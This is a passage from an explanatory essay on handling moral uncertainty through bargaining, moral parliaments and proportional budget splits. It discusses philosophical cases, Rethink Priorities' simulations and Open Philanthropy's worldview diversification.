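Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate this with Mining Safari, in which ten giraffes are trapped in shaft A of a flooding mine and twenty canaries in shaft B. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries, and partly blocking both kills them all. You have equal credence in Singer's view, on which a canary counts as much as a giraffe, and a view of Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much. Singer's representative would block shaft B and Kagan's would block shaft A. Without a contract, the lottery has an expected value of 15 on Singer's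 view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Based on the number of survivors, blocking neither shaft is worth 18 on Singer's view and 9 on Kagan's (Kaczmarek and colleagues give 16 and 8), so both representatives agree to leave the shafts alone whoever wins the lottery.

In Trolley the moral views have nothing to agree on, so there is still a 10% chance that you push George. Many people find it absurd that a random draw could make it appropriate to kill someone when you are 90% sure that doing so is wrong. Kaczmarek and colleagues are divided, with one finding randomising plausible and another finding it "wildly unattractive".

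In Newberry and Ord's moral parliament, delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that the winner will be chosen by proportional chances voting. Under this system, an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, so even a large majority has a reason to offer concessions to a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Views with 40% of her credence permit the pie, views with 50% permit the linguine and views with 30% permit the curry. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

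Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a similar alternative to their own lottery. If the representatives agree on a contract, you follow it, and otherwise you choose the option that was most likely to win the lottery. In Trolley, this gives the sensible answer that you leave George alone. But the minority has bargaining power only because the representatives expect a lottery that never takes place. If they don't agree on a contract, the largest bloc gets everything it wants. If such a parliament voted on Jane's whole fortune in Torn Up, a theory with 60% credence could win all of it.

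Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a related objection about money. Suppose a donor is torn between a charity for the poor and one for animals. With constant returns, the Nash formula ranks splitting the money and flipping a weighted coin to decide which charity gets everything equally. But people drawn to splitting would seldom be just as happy with the coin. Moral Marketplace Theory recommends the split, since it is the starting point and the coin offers no gain. However, it can't explain why the split is better than the coin, because the two have the same expected value on each moral theory.

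### Trading across decisions

Bargaining over a single budget doesn't fully answer the objection that fixed shares ignore the stakes. When a donor has only two charities to choose from and the theories disagree about which is better, any change to the split that is better according to one theory is worse according to the other. The split therefore stays the same, even if the charities are almost equally good on one theory and hugely different on the other. A trade requires a second decision that can be changed in favor of the theory with little at stake in the first.

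Plant's example is Meat or Salad. You have 40% credence in a view on which eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% in a view that permits both meals, and you would prefer the meat. A plate with 60% of a salad and 40% of a meat dish would be a poor compromise, and so would a lottery. A better deal is for the second view's representative to give up the meat, which matters little to it, in exchange for something later. If the second view is utilitarian, for example, you might eat the salad and do more charity work than you otherwise would. The second view's representative, with 60% of the credence, could insist on the meat, but it would then lose the first representative's cooperation on decisions it cares more about.

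Bargaining can take account of how much is at stake for each moral view without a common unit for comparing stakes across views. Each view's representative compares decisions only by its own theory's standards and concedes on those where it has least to lose.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a numerical example of such a trade, called Two Binary Choices. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and she must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense morality. Each pair of numbers below gives the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second.

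| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats the two choices together, the Nash solution is to let two die and fund work on extinction risk. She then follows each theory on the choice where that theory assigns the higher stakes. If she treats them separately, the theories conflict directly on each choice, and the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. Her expected score is then zero on both theories, and she has a one-in-four chance of scoring −9 on both.

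Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. The verdict depends on how many decisions Jenny considers at once, and any stopping point short of her whole life seems arbitrary. Mainly for this reason, and because of the coin-toss objection, they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of MEC. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that the version published in 2024 instead finds bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior to MEC.

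Newberry and Ord's parliament faces the same dilemma. If it handles decisions one by one, it can make a series of choices that is worse than some other series according to every theory. If it handles them all together, the calculation becomes too complex to carry out. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense to choose which decisions to put before the parliament.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a more definite rule, which they call decisionism. A person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should consider them together. Nobody can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life, except perhaps someone about to die, so the rule doesn't require one.

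This handles Jenny's case well, but it makes the right choice depend on a person's capacity to plan. Two donors with the same money and the same credences could reach different bargains because one can settle on a ten-year plan and the other can't. Plant takes this as a reminder that planning a life is complicated even for someone certain about morality. His example is a student with 40% credence that reducing existential risk is the priority and 60% that poverty is. If the student considered career and donations separately, each would be split 40–60, although a career divided between AI safety research and international development may achieve little in either. The student could instead consider them together, specialise in one field and give much more of the money to the other.

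Long-term deals also have to allow for changes in the student's credences. Suppose the student expects that studying moral philosophy would bring both credences to 50%. The poverty representative would lose resources and so would oppose it, even though the student wants to find out which view is correct. Plant suggests adding undecided representatives, who could form a view as the student learns more, but doesn't work out how they would bargain.

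## What it implies for splitting money across worldviews and causes

Rethink Priorities used its tool to simulate how effective altruists, who belong to a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, might divide a budget. It based the delegates on a 2019 survey that asked members which moral view they identified with most. About 67% chose utilitarianism, 12% another form of consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), 8% virtue ethics and 3.5% deontology, while 9.5% gave another answer. Two-thirds of the delegates therefore represented utilitarian worldviews. A quarter of those represented negative utilitarianism, which values relieving suffering but not creating pleasure, because a quarter of the utilitarians in the survey leaned toward it.

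The survey left much of the seat allocation to Rethink Priorities' judgment. Rethink Priorities gave the most seats to two worldviews that value present and future individuals equally. It also gave many to egalitarianism to represent members who care mainly about animals, although the question about moral views did not identify those members. Under the Moral Marketplace, such choices directly change how much money each worldview gets. The survey also recorded how members differ from one another, not how uncertain each member is, so the seats are closer to a head count than to anyone's credences.

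The delegates chose among nine invented projects. Three were in global health and development (tuberculosis, direct transfers and the just treatment of humans), three in animal welfare (Lawyers for Chickens, Shrimp Welfare and Happier Animals Now) and three in global catastrophic risk (pandemics, AI and the Cassandra Fund).

| Method | What it funded |
|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | Work on catastrophic risk |
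| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked choice | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Something in every area, but little for standard global health projects |
| Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread, very similar under both |

These runs assumed diminishing returns, but Rethink Priorities found the same general pattern without that assumption. The marketplace therefore spreads money largely because worldviews disagree about which project is best.

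We can learn little from the simulation about which causes deserve money. Rethink Priorities designed the projects to bring out differences between worldviews, and its staff found it hard to agree on the numbers even after many hours of discussion. Those numbers can determine the result. With a large enough scale, a charity for artists ranks first under almost every worldview. If the Cassandra Fund has no downside and a 10% chance of success, it ranks first under roughly half the worldviews even at a fairly modest scale. With equal seats and constant returns, the marketplace would then give it about half the budget.

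### Why a split by worldview is not a split by cause

Several worldviews can favour the same project, as a later parliament on global health shows. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, uses numerical weights to compare outcomes such as preventing a death and doubling someone's income for a year. Rethink Priorities turned these weights into one worldview and added four variants: one valuing deaths averted by the years of life left, one with ten times the weight on income, one with five times the weight on disability, and one that also counts farmed animals.

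The parliament funds four charities. MiracleFeet, which treats clubfoot in children, comes first under GiveWell's weights, the disability variant and the animal variant. A programme that gives children malaria drugs comes first by years of life left, and Heifer International, which gives farm animals to poor families, comes first under the income variant. With equal seats and constant returns, MiracleFeet would get 60% of the budget, the other two would get 20% each, and the fourth charity, which provides contraception, would get nothing.

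Rethink Priorities ran the parliament with diminishing returns. When every delegate used GiveWell's weights, MEC gave Heifer about 18% of the budget. Adding an equal number of animal-focused delegates lowered that share. The marketplace gave similar results to MEC, while maximin gave Heifer even less.

| Charity | Score on GiveWell's weights | Score when farmed animals count |
|---|---|---|
| MiracleFeet | 1,299 | 1,169 |
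| Malaria drugs | 1,106 | 998 |
| Heifer International | 826 | 366 |
| Contraception | 454 | 419 |

These scores suggest how the tool handles diminishing returns. If the good done grows with the square root of the money, a parliament using only GiveWell's weights gives Heifer 18.0%, which matches the reported figure. With both groups of delegates, the same curve gives Heifer 11.2% under MEC. Under the marketplace, it gives Heifer 11.5% if each worldview's share is allocated as though the other's were not being spent, and 17.9% if each allocation takes the other into account. Only the 11.5% is close to MEC's figure, so the tool probably allocates each share separately. In the three-view example, allocating separately gave pandemic prevention 43% of the budget instead of 20%, so the tool is likely to give large shares to projects that several worldviews like.

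The tool can also divide money between strategies. *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources*, from Rethink Priorities, models four views of how effective altruism should grow: as a mass movement, as a small, committed group working mainly on AI safety, as a committed group spread across causes, or by appealing to mainstream philanthropists. The five invented projects include AI safety videos and groups at elite universities. Rethink Priorities gives no marketplace allocation for this parliament and does not endorse the model's conclusions, because it lacks reliable data on what such projects achieve. The case for proportional shares is also weaker here, because much of the disagreement is a factual one about which strategy works.

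### Two reasons to diversify

In Plant's Poverty or Robots case, a donor is split 60–40 between existential risk and global poverty. Diminishing returns and moral uncertainty can both give her reason to diversify. Her first view is total utilitarianism, on which fighting poverty is also valuable but hundreds of times less cost-effective than reducing existential risk. Her second is a person-affecting view, on which morality is about making people happy, not creating happy people.

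Suppose the ratio is 300 to 1, the donor has $1 million, and returns follow the square-root curve. If she were certain of total utilitarianism, she would give about $11 to poverty because of diminishing returns. The marketplace gives poverty $400,000, almost all of it because of her moral uncertainty. But a donor who is certain of one view, on which one cause is only twice as effective as another, would split her money 80–20 on the same curve. The percentages alone therefore don't show whether a split comes from moral uncertainty or diminishing returns.

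Diminishing returns seldom give a small donor a reason to split her budget, because she gives too little to use up a cause's best opportunities. But moral uncertainty is as much a reason for her to split as for a donor with $100 million.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is the moral priority. Under MEC, a donor in Poverty or Robots would give everything to existential risk even with 1% credence in total utilitarianism. Plant concludes that with proportional shares, she would instead fund longtermist work according to her credence in the moral views that support it. Someone almost certain of those views would still give it almost everything, and a sceptic with some credence in them would give it something. Plant also points out that a person could be certain of total utilitarianism and still reject longtermism because she doubts that anyone can predictably influence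 the distant future.

### Worldview diversification at Open Philanthropy

Kaczmarek and colleagues say that the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have promised to give away billions of dollars, apparently in line with Proportionality. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded their grant-making organisation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), called its approach "worldview diversification". In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), he defined this as putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. He said that it did not mean an even split, and he offered no formula. His worldviews also combine moral beliefs with beliefs about facts and methods, whereas the tool keeps facts separate.

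Karnofsky first argues against diversifying. Malaria nets prevent the loss of a year of life for about $100. Corporate campaigns spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gets two years of life that are 25% better, that is worth about 100 hen-years per dollar. The campaigns then do 10,000 times as much good as nets if a chicken's year counts as much as a human's, and no good if chickens don't suffer in a way that matters. It would be a coincidence if the two did about equal good, so one worldview is probably a far better guide than the other.

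His first argument for diversifying anyway rests on diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten worldviews, giving under one of them does five times as much good as giving under any other, and ten times the money does only twice the good. If one grant does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others, giving all ten grants to the best does 10 units, while giving one to each does 5 + 9 = 14. This reasoning involves comparing all the worldviews on one scale and maximising the total, so it is closer to MEC than to the marketplace. Karnofsky limits the argument to worldviews with fairly similar expected value.

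A second argument treats worldviews as people with different values. Before knowing who would be rich, they might agree that anyone with far more money than the others should fund everyone's main causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. On Karnofsky's rough numbers, the rich person would lose only half the good she could have done by her own standards. This is closer to the marketplace because each worldview has a claim on the money, but the size of the claim depends on how much the money can achieve, not on the credence in the worldview.

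Karnofsky also mentions practical benefits, such as having staff ready to expand work on a cause if the funder changes its mind. The funder gave to each cause until returns seemed to fall sharply or the money would clearly do more elsewhere, using cash transfers to poor people as a rough benchmark. He thought the policy made no sense for an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, whereas the marketplace has no minimum budget.

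A 2018 update from Open Philanthropy came closer to the marketplace. It described dividing capital into buckets, perhaps one for a long-term perspective and another for a near-term one. Each bucket would fund whichever causes best served its goals, so the long-term bucket might pay for both pandemic preparedness and better decision-making. The funder would consider its credence in each worldview when setting each bucket's share. Neither the 2016 statement nor the 2018 update makes the shares equal to the credences, so while both show a large funder diversifying under moral uncertainty, they are poor evidence that it follows the proportional rule.

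### How much to give

The tool starts with a fixed budget, but a person can apply the same principle to everything she owns. In Plant's Partial Singerian case, someone has 10% credence in Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries should give away a large part of their resources, and 90% in common-sense views on which such giving is good but not required. Plant says she would give away the 10% of her resources allotted to Singer's view, plus a little from the common-sense share.

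Under MEC, even a small credence in Singer's view can require someone to give away all their spare money, because giving is permissible on every view they think possible, while keeping the money might be seriously wrong. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord suggest limiting this demand by also counting the person's self-interested reasons. Kaczmarek and colleagues, following the philosopher Leora Sung, object that MEC would then sometimes forbid people to act against their own interests. Their own theory avoids this problem. In Nets or Wheels, the case of George and his dream car, George may give away either the Singerian share alone or the whole sum.

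This makes the demands of morality rise gradually with a person's credence in a demanding view, which is attractive. But it matters whether the 10% is a single claim or a yearly claim on whatever she has left. Giving away 10% of the remainder each year for ten years would use up 65% of her savings. If the views own their shares, the Singerian view has no further claim on her savings once its share has been given away, although it would have a claim on new income.

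### Savings and changing credences

The same question arises when one view saves its share. Suppose a donor with $100,000 is evenly divided between a view that prioritises poverty and one that prioritises future generations. She spends the poverty view's $50,000 at once and invests the other $50,000 until it doubles. If she then divides the $100,000 by her current credences, which are still even, the poverty view gets another $50,000. The poverty view will have directed $100,000 in total, while the view that saved will have only $50,000, so dividing the money again penalises saving.

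Lloyd has a good reason for using current credences, which is that a person who has largely given up a theory shouldn't remain under the "dead hand" of her past beliefs. Lloyd proposes that she imagine she had always had her present credences and evidence, work out what the theories' representatives would have agreed to, and carry out the part that concerns today's decision. If one theory's representative gave way last year in return for a concession now, and she has since lost most of her confidence in that theory, she owes it less.

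The difficulty is that the representatives make their agreements expecting the decision-maker to keep them. In one of Lloyd's examples, a theory's representative gives way on a first purchase in return for about 75 of the 100 units in a second purchase, which has only a 20% chance of arising. If the second purchase does arise, Lloyd recommends the agreement the representatives would have made if they had known it was coming, which gives the theory only about 55 units. That removes much of the point of insuring against an uncertain event.

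Keeping a separate account for each view would protect savings but make changes in credence hard to handle. If the donor's credence in the poverty view falls from 50% to 40% after she has spent its whole account, there is no money left in it to transfer to the other views. A workable compromise is to leave savings in their existing accounts and apply new credences only to new income. She may then have to spend some money according to a theory she no longer believes.

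### Paying for moral research

In Plant's Wise Philanthropist case, the poverty representative opposes the donor studying moral philosophy because it expects to lose part of its share if she does. The case is slightly odd, because a donor who expects study to move her credence in a particular direction already has a reason to move it now. But even if study could move her credences either way, a representative might have as much to lose as to gain and so refuse to pay for it.

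Lloyd answers that each representative is certain of its own theory and so expects good research to support it. Suppose an infallible oracle will reveal the true theory for a fee. The donor has 100 units to spend and equal credence in two theories. Under each theory, its favourite purchase is worth 10 points a unit and a compromise is worth 9. Without the oracle, the representatives agree on the compromise, worth 900 points to each. With the oracle, each expects to control all 100 units and get 1,000 points minus the fee, so both would pay any fee worth less than 100 points, which is also the limit under MEC.

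This works well for an oracle, but it gives the representatives of improbable views a strange incentive. With a budget of $1 million, the representative of a view with 1% credence controls $10,000. It would be willing to spend $9,000 on the oracle, since it is certain that the oracle would confirm its view and so give it control of the other $990,000. Real moral research is also fallible. A representative who is certain of its theory might still expect the donor to reject it because of a clever argument, and would then have a reason to oppose the research.

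### What other donors fund

Under the marketplace, a donor splits her own money according to her credences, regardless of what others already fund. Suppose her credences favour a 60–40 split between existential risk and poverty, and other donors have given $90 million to existential risk and $10 million to poverty. If she has $1 million, she gives $600,000 to existential risk and $400,000 to poverty. If she wanted to correct for the other donations, she would instead give the whole $1 million to poverty to bring the overall total closer to 60–40.

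Other donors' spending can affect what each share of a donor's budget buys. If they have already funded the best work on existential risk, her total utilitarian share should go to the best remaining opportunity, which might even be in poverty relief. Adjusting her giving so that the overall total matches her credences is harder to justify, because the answer depends on whose spending she counts. Her friends, the effective altruism movement and the whole world may divide their money very differently, and she has no obvious reason to choose one of them as the baseline.

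Another criticism concerns donors who split their money because they want a balanced record of their own. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that philosophers have mostly neglected proportional diversification, and cite one short critical discussion by Hilary Greaves and others. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give to malaria nets or deworming. He thinks nets are slightly better in expectation, but he believes each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run, so splitting the money might reduce the chance that he achieves nothing to 25%. Greaves and colleagues argue that this kind of caution protects the difference he makes himself and does not express pure concern for how well the world goes.

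Avoiding risk in one's own results can lead to a worse outcome when two people do it. In one example, each person can choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risks are linked so that if both choose the risky project, exactly one of them succeeds. People who dislike risk in their own results choose the safe project, and together they save four lives and do some harm. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives for certain without the harm.

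This argument is about uncertainty over facts, and the case for proportional shares doesn't depend on disliking risk. But the argument still gives donors a reason to question their motives for splitting. If ten donors have equal budgets and the same 60–40 credences, the causes receive the same amounts whether all ten split their money or six fund one cause and four fund the other. Both arrangements are equally good on each moral view. A donor who still insists on splitting her own money cares about something besides what the causes receive.

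### Where the credences come from

A donor can't use any of these methods to work out what her credences should be. Karnofsky doubted that the numbers in such calculations were well grounded, and in 2016 the funder had not yet worked out how much weight to give each worldview. The survey behind the simulated parliament can't supply those credences either, because the popularity of a moral view is weak evidence that it is true. Someone also had to decide which worldviews should represent the 9.5% of respondents who answered "other", and those seats control nearly a tenth of the budget.

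Small mistakes in credence do fairly little damage under the marketplace. If a donor overestimates her credence in a view by five percentage points, she misdirects 5% of her money. Under My Favorite Theory, a change from 49% to 51% can redirect all of it. Leaving out a plausible view is a more serious mistake, because the cause it favours then gets nothing unless another view also favours that cause.
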